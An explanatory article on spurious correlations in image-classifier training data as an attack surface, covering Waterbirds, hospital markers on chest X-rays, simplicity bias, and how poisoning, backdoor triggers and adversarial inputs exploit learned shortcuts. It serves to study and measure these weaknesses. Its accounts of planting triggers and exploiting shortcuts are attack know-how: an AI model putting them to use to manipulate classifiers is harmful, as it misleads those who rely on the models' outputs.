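# Spurious correlations in training data as an attack surface

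## Skewed training data, spurious features and kinds of attack

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link in a model's training data between the right answer and a feature that does not determine it. Photographs of cows mostly show grass, so a model trained on them may use grass as a sign of a cow and then make mistakes on cows at the beach. Most research on the subject concerns accidents of this kind, in which the setting changes and accuracy falls. But a person who knows that the model relies on grass can also steer its output by adding grass to a picture or removing it. Spurious correlations can therefore add to a system's attack surface, which is the set of points at which an outsider can act on it.

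### What training rewards

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, and training is the process of adjusting them. Most classifiers first compute a probability for each label. A loss function then scores that output against the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label: a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. Standard training, known in the literature as empirical risk minimisation, looks for the weights θ that make the average loss over n training examples as low as possible:

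L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, f the model with weights θ, and ℓ the loss on one example.

This formula uses only inputs and labels, and has no term for which part of the input should determine the model's decision. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that a model learning to tell waterbirds from landbirds is given pictures and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. Any feature that makes the label easier to guess lowers the average loss, even if it has nothing to do with birds. How much a network relies on one feature over another then depends partly on how easy each is to learn.

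### How data become unrepresentative

Some of these correlations exist in the world before anyone collects data. Waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds, so even a random sample of bird photographs would link water with waterbirds. The survey calls such correlations world-induced and distinguishes them from sampling-induced correlations, which arise because a dataset never matches the world exactly.

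The mismatch can come from how data is collected. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens in scans from different hospitals. A token can reveal the hospital, which helps a model if pneumonia is more common at one hospital than another. The mismatch can also come from how examples are selected. If every waterbird picture in a collection carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does, the signature predicts the label perfectly. Selection can also leave some combinations rare. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, show blond men. In a small dataset, chance alone can produce a pattern.

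The people who write and label examples can also introduce spurious correlations. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) discusses MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers produced the examples, and words such as "never" and "nobody" are disproportionately common in the contradictions. A model can score well by detecting those words and ignoring what the sentences mean.

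All of these are accidents. An attacker who tampers with training data can create the same kind of link on purpose.

### Core features, spurious features and Waterbirds

A core feature determines the correct label, as the animal's shape does in a picture of a cow. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. Which features are core depends on the task. If the task were to name the habitat in a picture of a bird on water, the water would be the core feature and the bird the spurious one.

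A correlation can be strong and still be spurious, although the literature does not fully agree on this. Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues instead that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The second view is more useful for security, because a feature that predicts the label perfectly in training is the kind an attacker would want to find.

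The standard illustration is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built in 2019. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted each one onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background and 5% on the other. The combinations of bird type and background define four groups.

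| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

The training counts come from *ExMap* (2024) and the test counts from *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026). *HSFM* lists 1,018 for the last training group, but the training counts add up to the known total of 4,795 only if that figure is 1,057.

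These counts show how well a model can do using the background alone. A model that ignores the picture and always outputs the overall proportions, 77% landbird and 23% waterbird, has an average cross-entropy of 0.54 on the training set. A second model that uses only the background, and outputs the proportions that go with it, has an average loss of 0.17. That is a reduction of more than two thirds, and the second model labels 95% of the training images correctly without having learned anything about birds. It mislabels all 240 images where bird and background disagree.

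Average accuracy hides this, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any single group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in the standard way, and it reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test images but 60.0% in the worst group. It classified every training image in all four groups correctly, so measuring accuracy on those images would not have exposed the problem. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to the 95% and 0% that a rule based only on the background would score.

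The test set splits each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, but the reported average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training set. Landbirds on land therefore make up 73% of the average and waterbirds on land about 1.2%, so a model could fail on every waterbird on land and lose little more than one percentage point.

The gap persists with newer models. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two models that learn from images paired with text. A simple classifier on top of their image features had a worst-group accuracy of 61.6% with CLIP and 67.4% with SigLIP 2. When every training bird stood on its matching background, these figures fell to 24.5% and 21.9%. The researchers' method pastes one object onto many random backgrounds and trains the model to encode the resulting pictures alike. This method reached about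 92% to 93%, even with the perfect correlation, but it works only where the spurious feature occupies a separate part of the image, and it requires knowing beforehand that the background is the problem.

*SpurLens* (2025) found accuracy gaps on Waterbirds even in multimodal language models that were not trained on it, but the pasted birds look unnatural, which may cause some of the errors. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared methods for reducing reliance on spurious features across several datasets, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Waterbirds therefore illustrates the problem well, but good results on it are weaker evidence that a remedy will work elsewhere.

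### What an attacker can touch

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attackers partly by what they control. Some can tamper with the model's weights or source code. For spurious features, the main cases are attackers who control the test-time inputs, the training data, or both.

An attacker who controls only test inputs can make adversarial examples. These are inputs altered on purpose, usually by a small bounded change, so that the model gets them wrong but a person would still label them correctly. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer alters inputs during training to raise the model's loss and trains the model on them with their correct labels. This usually somewhat reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs.

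Poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. In the simplest version, the attacker also writes false labels. Vassilev and colleagues use the term clean-label poisoning for attacks in which the attacker supplies examples but can't control their labels. This restriction is realistic in malware detection, where anybody can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software assigns the label.

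A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and a chosen pattern in the input, called the trigger, activates. For example, an attacker might add a small coloured square to some training images and label them all "waterbird". The model learns to link the square with that label, and the attacker can later add the square to any picture they want the model to classify as a waterbird. In the taxonomy, backdoor attacks are the only ones that require control of both training and test data, although an attacker can also plant a backdoor through the source code.

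If a model has already learned a shortcut from ordinary data, the attacker does not have to plant the correlation. Controlling the test input is enough, provided that the attacker can find the feature and set it without changing the correct label.

Researchers usually measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. For backdoors, they normally leave out inputs that already belong to the target class. On Waterbirds, the attack success rate can be calculated from group accuracy. If an attacker puts landbirds on water backgrounds to make the model classify them as waterbirds, the success rate is the error rate for landbirds on water, so 80% accuracy in that group means 20% success. This somewhat overstates the attack's effect, because the model would have misclassified some of those birds on any background.

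### What an attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, weights and training data, and can calculate how the loss responds to each pixel and change the image accordingly. Few real attackers have this much access, and researchers study the case mainly to test defences against the strongest attacks. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the replies. Some systems return only a label instead of probabilities, which makes the attack harder, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

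The taxonomy calls the range of partial knowledge between these gray-box. For spurious correlations, the most important case is an attacker who has the training data, or similar data, but no access to the model. This attacker can train a substitute model and develop an attack on it, which will often work on the real model too. Spurious features may allow a simpler method. Anyone with the Waterbirds training set can count how often each label appears with each background, without training anything. The count shows which correlations the model could have learned, but the attacker needs to query the model or have a good substitute to find out which ones it uses.

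### The size of a change

Claims about adversarial examples nearly always include a limit on how much the attacker may change the input. Researchers state this limit with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. For example, a grey image might have three pixels with brightness 100, 150 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. If an attacker changes these values to 103, 146 and 200, the changes are 3, −4 and 0.

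- The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes, ignoring their signs: 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares: √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, again ignoring the sign: 4.

Each norm permits different changes. If the attacker instead raises all three pixels by 4, the ℓ∞ size is still 4, but the ℓ1 size rises to 12 and the ℓ2 size to about 6.9. The difference is much larger in a real image. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and shifting each by 4 gives an ℓ∞ size of 4 but an ℓ2 size of about 1,550. A limit therefore means little unless the reader knows its norm and the brightness scale. Many papers run brightness from 0 to 1 and write the same ℓ∞ limit as 4/255.

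Norms suit faint changes spread over an image, but they indicate little about whether a change preserves the correct label. Replacing the background behind a gull is a large change by all three measures, but the bird is still a gull. A model might withstand every change within an ℓ∞ limit of 4 and still call the gull a landbird if someone replaces the sea with forest.

Attackers outside the laboratory do not always rely on small changes. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than calculating a minimal change to the pixels.

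## When a learned shortcut can be exploited

In the Waterbirds images, water backgrounds are correlated with waterbirds, but an attacker can exploit that correlation only if a model has learned to depend on it. Even then, the attack may fail if the attacker cannot change the background or if a person checks the result.

### Shortcuts, biases and ordinary errors

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* builds its definition from features and a task. Features range from raw pixels to attributes such as wing colour. A task T maps a set of input features to a separate set of target features, and some of the input features are relevant, meaning that they solve the task in the intended way. A function c gives each pair of features a correlation between 0 and 1. Two definitions follow:

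- A correlation c(f, t) between an input feature f and a target feature t is spurious if f is not one of the relevant features.
- A model has a shortcut if it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

A spurious correlation exists in the data whether or not a model learns to use it as a shortcut. Of two models trained on the same pictures, only one may use it. The definition of a shortcut covers the use of spurious features that arise by accident and of triggers, which are spurious features that an attacker plants. It sets no threshold for how much a model must use the feature, and in practice reliance is a matter of degree.

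Bias against a group is different from reliance on a shortcut, although the two overlap. The survey loosely describes bias as a tendency towards particular factors, often irrelevant or undesired ones, and gives the example of a credit-scoring system that relies on race or gender. That system uses a shortcut and also treats a group unfairly. A model that recognises cows by grass uses a shortcut that harms no social group. A speech recogniser might do badly on a rare accent simply because its training data contained too little of it, which is unfair to the speakers but involves no spurious feature.

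Models also make ordinary errors when conditions change. Fog lowers accuracy on birds by hiding the birds, whereas errors from a shortcut depend on the spurious feature. It can take several experiments to tell these apart. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and found that they lost half their predictive performance on scans from other hospitals. One explanation that did not involve a shortcut was that "positive" meant different things in the two datasets, since one took many images from scientific publications and the other took its labels from laboratory tests. The researchers therefore counted a scan in the second dataset as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the performance gap remained. Simpler models did not close it either, which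 left spurious correlations as the best explanation.

### The argument for an attack surface

For an attacker to control a model's output through a shortcut, six things must be true:

1. The feature predicts the label in the training data.
2. The model relies on the feature.
3. The reliance survives into use.
4. The attacker can discover it.
5. The attacker can set the feature cheaply without changing the correct label.
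6. Nobody checks for it.

An attacker can exploit a shortcut if they can find the feature it relies on and set that feature to change the model's output without changing the correct label. The attack then gets through unless someone checks.

Hospital markers on X-rays show why we need separate evidence that a feature predicts a label and that a model relies on it. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the scans from these two by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is the probability that a random scan with the disease ranks above a random scan without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).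 A network trained to identify the hospital got 99.95% of the NIH scans right, partly by using the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image.

None of this proves that a pneumonia model uses the hospital to make its predictions. To test that, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new scans from the same hospitals and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on scans from the same hospitals but fell to 0.641 on scans from Indiana. The models had learned to use the hospital when it helped predict pneumonia. DeGrave and colleagues tested reliance on a shortcut more directly, by swapping the left-right markers between a COVID-positive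 and a COVID-negative image. Giving an image the marker more common in positive images raised its predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them.

**Survival into use.** A hospital might remove the token by cropping the corners off its scans, but that would probably not be enough, because Zech and colleagues found that a model could identify the hospital from most individual regions of an NIH image. Training on more data does not guarantee that a model will avoid shortcuts either. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that foundation models still learn irrelevant features despite being trained on vast and varied datasets.

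Testing a model at a new hospital can catch a shortcut, but DeGrave and colleagues point out that some shortcuts work there too. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex in both of the study's datasets, so a model that used sex as a cue for COVID-19 might keep its accuracy. Outside tests can therefore miss shortcuts that keep working in new places, which are more useful to an attacker than those that stop working.

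Developers can overlook features that a model detects easily. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department scans from inpatient scans with 100% accuracy. Zech and colleagues learned why only after looking through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored images from one type of machine with inverted colours. An outsider without the images would have had little chance of guessing this.

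An attacker with the training data can automatically search it for correlations to exploit. In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for patterns strongly linked to particular labels. They used statistical controls to discard chance correlations and found that the remaining patterns changed predictions in predictable ways across several model architectures. These patterns are natural backdoors, which work like triggers even though nobody poisoned the data. Because they carry over between architectures, an attacker may be able to develop the attack without querying the target model.

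Whether an attacker can exploit a shortcut depends on whether they can set the feature it relies on. A patient can't choose the token on an X-ray, but the technician can, and so can anyone able to edit the stored file. A dishonest clinic that wanted to bill for more pneumonia cases could therefore exploit this shortcut.

Whether an attacker can exploit a shortcut also depends on where the input comes from. An attacker can replace the background in an uploaded photograph in minutes, but would have to alter the landscape if the same model ran on a wildlife camera beside a lake. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) treats the need to carry out an attack in the physical world as a separate constraint from what the attacker wants the input to look like.

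Attackers cannot change some features. A patient, for example, cannot change sex to get a different reading of an X-ray. But a group of attackers may not need to change anything if it can choose which member to send. Gilmer and colleagues describe a group of banned people who want to get any one member past face-recognition cameras. If the system used a fixed trait as a shortcut, the group could send someone whose trait made them more likely to get past.

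A disguise raises a different difficulty because it may work by hiding core features instead of exploiting a shortcut. In a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, eight US Marines tried to reach a robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. According to PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023), the Marines beat the algorithm in less than a day, after engineers had spent six days training it. Two Marines hid in a cardboard box. The correct label was still "human", but the box covered their human shape, so even a detector with no shortcuts might have missed them. Two others somersaulted for 300 metres, which is better evidence of a shortcut because their bodies stayed in view and only their posture and movement changed. The detector had perhaps learned to look for people walking upright.

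An attacker can also change an image so much that its correct label changes. If they replace a gull with a crow, a model that answers "landbird" is right.

Developers could look for shortcuts before release, but *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) warns that researchers may focus on high performance without realising that shortcuts might exist. Its example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Many scans labelled "collapsed lung" show patients who already have a drain, and models did worse when the researchers left those scans out.

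People can also check inputs while the system is in use, and an attacker then has to fool them as well as the software. Gilmer and colleagues argue that, at a checkpoint with a guard, an impostor would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to a pair of glasses that fools only the software. Spurious features vary a lot in how noticeable they are to people. A strange pattern on a pair of glasses may attract attention, but a photograph of a gull in front of trees looks ordinary.

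### Three objections

A core feature that causes the outcome is hard to game, because changing it tends to change the correct answer too. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) illustrate this with a hiring filter that favours people who contribute to open-source software. If contributing makes people better engineers, an applicant who contributes more changes both the prediction and the truth, which they call improvement. If contributions are only a sign of skill, contributing more changes only the prediction, which they call gaming. This distinction offers a way to answer the objection that a model without shortcuts is no safer because attackers can fake any feature, core or spurious.

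Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* that a classifier using only causal features can reach zero error after applicants respond to it. In their running example, income is causal because it helps determine whether someone repays a loan, while education correlates with repayment only because both depend on social background. The result requires that hidden factors make the outcome uncertain only within a bounded region, and that moving out of that region takes no more effort than applicants are willing to make. It still holds if applicants then become willing to make more effort. The theorem assumes that applicants really change their features, so it doesn't cover forged payslips. The experiments used only synthetic data.

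A spurious feature doesn't always lead to gaming either. In an example from Miller and colleagues, practice raises skill, skill raises contributions, and the filter counts only contributions. Suppose an applicant adds p units of practice and c units of contributions, and gains c from the filter minus the effort required. If the effort is ½p² + ½c², the best choice is p = 0 and c = 1, which is pure gaming. If practice makes contributing easier, so that the effort is p² − pc + ½c², the best choice is p = 1 and c = 2, and the applicant's skill rises by 1. Whether gaming occurs therefore depends on the effort each action takes as well as the features the model uses. The objection is correct that core features can be forged, but forging them is often harder or changes the correct label.

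A second objection, that optimised attacks are stronger anyway, is correct about strength. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes an adversary who can only add one specific pattern as "highly constrained". A white-box attacker who can change every pixel has far more options, and removing a shortcut may do nothing to stop them.

Many attackers lack the access and expertise that optimised attacks require. Gilmer and colleagues compare computing an alteration to a stop sign with knocking the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients, the calculations behind most optimised attacks, to evade a network intrusion detector.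 They thought it more practical to make simple changes without any knowledge of the model. This is one research group's assessment of one field, and some attacks may have gone unnoticed. Still, it is a reason not to ignore a weakness just because a stronger attack exists.

An attack produces a distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier is trained on and the data it receives in use. In the model of Góis and colleagues, the new distribution depends on the classifier and on how much people will spend to change its output, so replacing the classifier also changes the shift. A fixed set of unusual pictures cannot represent an attacker who examines the classifier before choosing pictures.

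Suppose that 5% of the landbird photographs sent to a website have water in the background, and that the model mislabels 20% of those and no others. Its error rate on landbirds is then 1%, and a developer who looks only at average accuracy would not see a larger problem. An attacker who puts water behind every landbird succeeds 20% of the time against the same model. If the attacker can test ten such pictures privately and submit one that works, the chance of having at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, assuming that each picture succeeds or fails independently.

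Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, describes the same contrast for software in general. A reliable program has to withstand random faults, which Schneier calls "Murphy's computer", while a secure program has to withstand an intelligent opponent who looks for the worst possible failure at the worst possible time. Schneier calls this "Satan's computer", a term borrowed from Anderson and Roger Needham.

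### Measuring exploitability

To measure how far a shortcut gives control over a model, start with n inputs that neither belong to the target label nor already receive it from the model. Insert the spurious feature into each and count how many move to the target label. Then go back to the original inputs, make a control insertion of equal size, and count again. Exploitability is the difference:

E = (number moved by the feature − number moved by the control) / n

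The control is necessary because any large insertion can disturb a model or cover part of the object. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped X-ray markers, they also swapped random patches of the same size as a control. Swapping the markers changed the output significantly more.

In this example with invented numbers, a model correctly labels 500 photographs of landbirds on land. A tester pastes a strip of water along the bottom fifth of each picture, and the model changes its label to "waterbird" for 190 of them (38%). A strip of gravel in the same place changes the label for 45 (9%). E is therefore 0.38 − 0.09 = 0.29, or 29 percentage points. If 30 photographs changed label with both strips, then 160 changed only with water and 15 only with gravel, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for E runs from 24.5 to 33.5 points.

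Now suppose the strip covers the bottom half of the picture, and water changes the model's prediction for 60% of the photographs and gravel for 52%. The attack success rate is higher than before, but E is only 8 points. A developer who looked only at the success rate would teach the model to ignore water, which would do little to stop this attack because most of the effect comes from hiding the bird.

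A strip of gravel may change the pixels less than a strip of water of the same area, because gravel can look more like the ground it replaces. It is better to match both the area and the amount of pixel change, and to average over several control materials. When there are many possible labels, a second control is useful. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026), a study of attacks on image encoders, measures how far an altered image moves towards the intended label and subtracts its average movement towards 16 other randomly chosen labels. A change that pushes the image towards every label at once then scores about zero.

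E measures only how the model responds. A tester can paste a hospital token into a thousand files and get a high score, although no patient could do the same at the X-ray machine. The score should therefore be reported with a description of the attacker: who could insert the feature, how much effort that would take, and who would see the result.

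## How training turns skew into reliance

Even a classifier that makes the best use of its training data will rely on a spurious feature if the data are skewed enough. A calculation with two features shows how much skew is enough. Neural networks often rely on spurious features more than this calculation predicts, because they learn some features more easily than others and can pick up a correlation from a few examples.

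### Weighing two cues

Suppose a classifier has to sort pictures into waterbirds and landbirds, which are equally common. The bird's appearance indicates the correct label in only 90% of the pictures, because some birds are blurred or half hidden. The background matches the label in 95%. Within each class the two cues are independent, so misleading backgrounds are equally common behind blurred and clear birds.

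The best way to combine independent cues is to add up their log-odds. A cue that is right with probability p gets the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The bird cue therefore gets a weight of ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, and the background gets ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Each weight counts towards the label its cue indicates, and the model predicts the label with the larger total. A model that adds up weighted cues and trains on enough of these pictures will learn these weights because they minimize average cross-entropy.

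The background has a weight of 2.94 and the bird cue has a weight of 2.20, so when they disagree, the classifier always follows the background. This makes it right 95% of the time in training, five points more than with the bird cue alone, but an attacker who chooses the background can make it wrong every time.

If the background matches the label in only 80% of the training pictures, its weight falls to 1.39 and the bird cue determines the prediction. The classifier is then right 90% of the time whatever the background. By changing the background, the attacker can only shift the classifier's confidence. Where the bird cue is right, replacing a matching background with a misleading one lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.97 to 0.69.

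| Background matches label in training | Weight of background | Accuracy in training | Accuracy when the attacker sets the background | Probability of correct label, bird cue right but background misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 90% | 90% | 0.69 |
| 89% | 2.09 | 90% | 90% | 0.53 |
| 91% | 2.31 | 91% | 0% | 0.47 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 95% | 0% | 0.32 |

Between 89% and 91%, accuracy in training rises by one point while accuracy under attack drops from 90% to zero. The change is abrupt only because each cue has two possible values. In real pictures, some birds are clearer than others, and the attack would work first on the unclear ones.

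A shift in confidence can still help an attacker, for example if a system acts only on predictions above 0.9. Weak cues can also add up. If the background and a photographer's signature each match the label in 80% of pictures, independently of each other, their combined weight is 2.77, which is more than the bird cue's. An attacker who can set both therefore gets a wrong answer every time.

The calculation assumes that the bird cue is sometimes wrong. In Waterbirds the species always determines the label, so a cue that identified the species perfectly would get unlimited weight and the background would get none. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained still reached only 60% accuracy on its worst group. One reason is that a feature can determine the label but still be hard to read from the pixels.

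In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) give each feature a separability m, which measures how far apart its values lie for the two classes relative to their spread. For a single number with mean +μ in one class, mean −μ in the other and standard deviation σ, m is μ²/σ². If the spurious feature matches the label in every training example, their formula for group accuracy gives the best linear classifier an accuracy of Φ((m₁ − m₂)/√(m₁ + m₂)) on examples where the spurious feature is reversed. Here m₁ is the separability of the core feature, m₂ is that of the spurious feature, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 4, the accuracy is 9%. Swapping the two values raises it to 91%, even though the spurious feature still matches the label in every training example.

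### Easy features and hard features

Both calculations describe the best linear classifier. Neural networks can learn much more complicated rules, but they often learn simple ones instead. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels or location, and it learned to use location. When the researchers placed the shapes elsewhere, its accuracy fell to chance.

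The network's design partly determines which feature is easy to learn. This network was fully connected, so every pixel position had its own weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, would have prevented the shortcut. They list the training data, loss function and optimisation method as other influences.

A network trained with cross-entropy tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, because each example's gradient is scaled by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With two classes, p starts at about 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised p to 0.99, the scaling factor is fifty times smaller, which leaves little gradient for learning harder features.

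Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how far this goes in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They stacked a handwritten digit from MNIST and a small photograph of a vehicle from CIFAR-10 one above the other. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to choose between the two labels. They trained four common types of image network on 50,000 of these pairs.

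All four networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Randomly swapping the vehicles between test images had no effect on the output, while swapping the digits reduced accuracy to chance. The networks could have learned the vehicles too, since a network trained on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy. If the intended task were to recognise vehicles, anyone able to change the digit would control the output.

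The digit was a perfect predictor, but in another experiment, which used lists of numbers, Shah and colleagues made the easy feature less predictive than the harder ones. A single cut on the easy feature separated the two classes, but noise limited its accuracy to 95%. On each harder feature, the classes alternated in seven bands and the feature predicted the label perfectly. Six networks of different sizes reached test accuracies of 94.0% to 94.9%, and all fell to about 50% when the researchers shuffled the easy feature. When the easy feature was left out of the training data, the same networks learned the harder ones and reached 100%. The log-odds calculation would have given the harder features all the weight.

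Shah and colleagues also looked for one small change that would fool a network on any input. For a network trained on the stacked pictures, 99.3% of this change fell on the digit. Three types of network trained on the number lists had nearly the same weak point, which suggests an attacker could find it using a substitute model.

These datasets are artificial, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier measures of simplicity bias depend on carefully controlled data. Some evidence comes from more ordinary images. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) found that models trained on Waterbirds and on Imagenette, a set of photographs, used only a few combinations of the inputs. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that, in tasks where texture matters most, networks learned from a few broad,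 gradual patterns of light and dark, even though the fine detail predicted the label better.

### When the core feature catches up

Recent theory asks how much skew it takes for the easy feature to win, and whether the core feature can catch up later. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for a simplified network. If the core feature has strength β_c, the spurious feature has strength β_s, and the two agree in a share α of the training data, the network learns the spurious feature faster at the start exactly when

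β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

The spurious feature has to be more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature at 95% agreement, and more than 1.67 times at 80% agreement.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study how a spurious feature competes with a core feature during training. In their data, the core feature is whether two inputs are equal. This determines the label, but neither input predicts it alone. A third input is spurious and disagrees with the label in only a share λ of examples. They prove that a network with one hidden layer learns the spurious input first, at an exponential rate. Learning of the core feature is then suppressed because the network already gets most examples right. If λ is small enough relative to the number of inputs, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the spurious input agrees with the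 label and 0% on the rest. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the core feature in isolation.

With a larger minority, the core feature can catch up. In an idealised version with one neuron, the spurious feature's contribution first settles at ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the minority's share of the data. For a 5% minority this is 2.94, the same weight as in the bird example. The core feature then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is 0.28 for a 5% minority and 0.09 for a 1% minority. In simulations of the full network with enough minority examples, the core feature overtook the spurious one, but the network kept both in separate groups of neurons. Some remedies rely on networks learning both features, and retrain only the last layer to change how much each one counts.

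More training data can have a similar effect. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule is

bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits needed per label

where N is the number of training examples. A simple rule is cheap to describe, but every label it predicts poorly adds to the bill. Suppose that recognising birds takes 1,000 more bits to describe than recognising backgrounds, and that it predicts the label perfectly. A background rule that is right 95% of the time costs 0.29 extra bits per picture, so the bird rule becomes cheaper at about 3,500 pictures. If the background is right 99% of the time, this takes about 12,400 pictures. If the background is always right, no amount of data is enough.

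The researchers tested the theory on handwritten digits with an easy spurious cue (colour) and a hard one (a set of watermarks). Across versions of the task, the amount of data at which the theory predicted a switch correlated at 0.976 with the amount at which networks switched. As the data grew, networks given the colour cue moved from colour to the digit's shape, while those given the watermarks moved from shape to the watermarks. Collecting more data can therefore remove one exploitable shortcut and create another that is harder to spot. The theory assumes that each rule uses separate features, whereas the networks shifted gradually and mixed them.

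A network's reliance on a shortcut may change even while the shortcut remains available in the data. This qualifies the view of Geirhos and colleagues that shortcut opportunities rarely disappear with more data.

The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, also matters. In simple linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns patterns one by one, starting with the strongest. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that an idealised form of Muon, a newer optimiser, learns them all at the same speed. This may not be safer, since the paper cites earlier work suggesting that faster learning can increase reliance on spurious features. Optimisation may not be the only cause of simplicity bias. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes research that found this bias in untrained networks with random weights.

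Researchers can sometimes overcome the bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reused the stacked digits and vehicles and found networks that do use the vehicles. Its method treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features. This is progress, since many standard methods had failed the same test, but the test has only two features and both are known.

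### Correlations from a handful of examples

In all of these cases the spurious feature is common in the training data, but it does not have to be. One face-recognition training set contained a picture of Tony Blair in front of a pink background, and the resulting model gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background.

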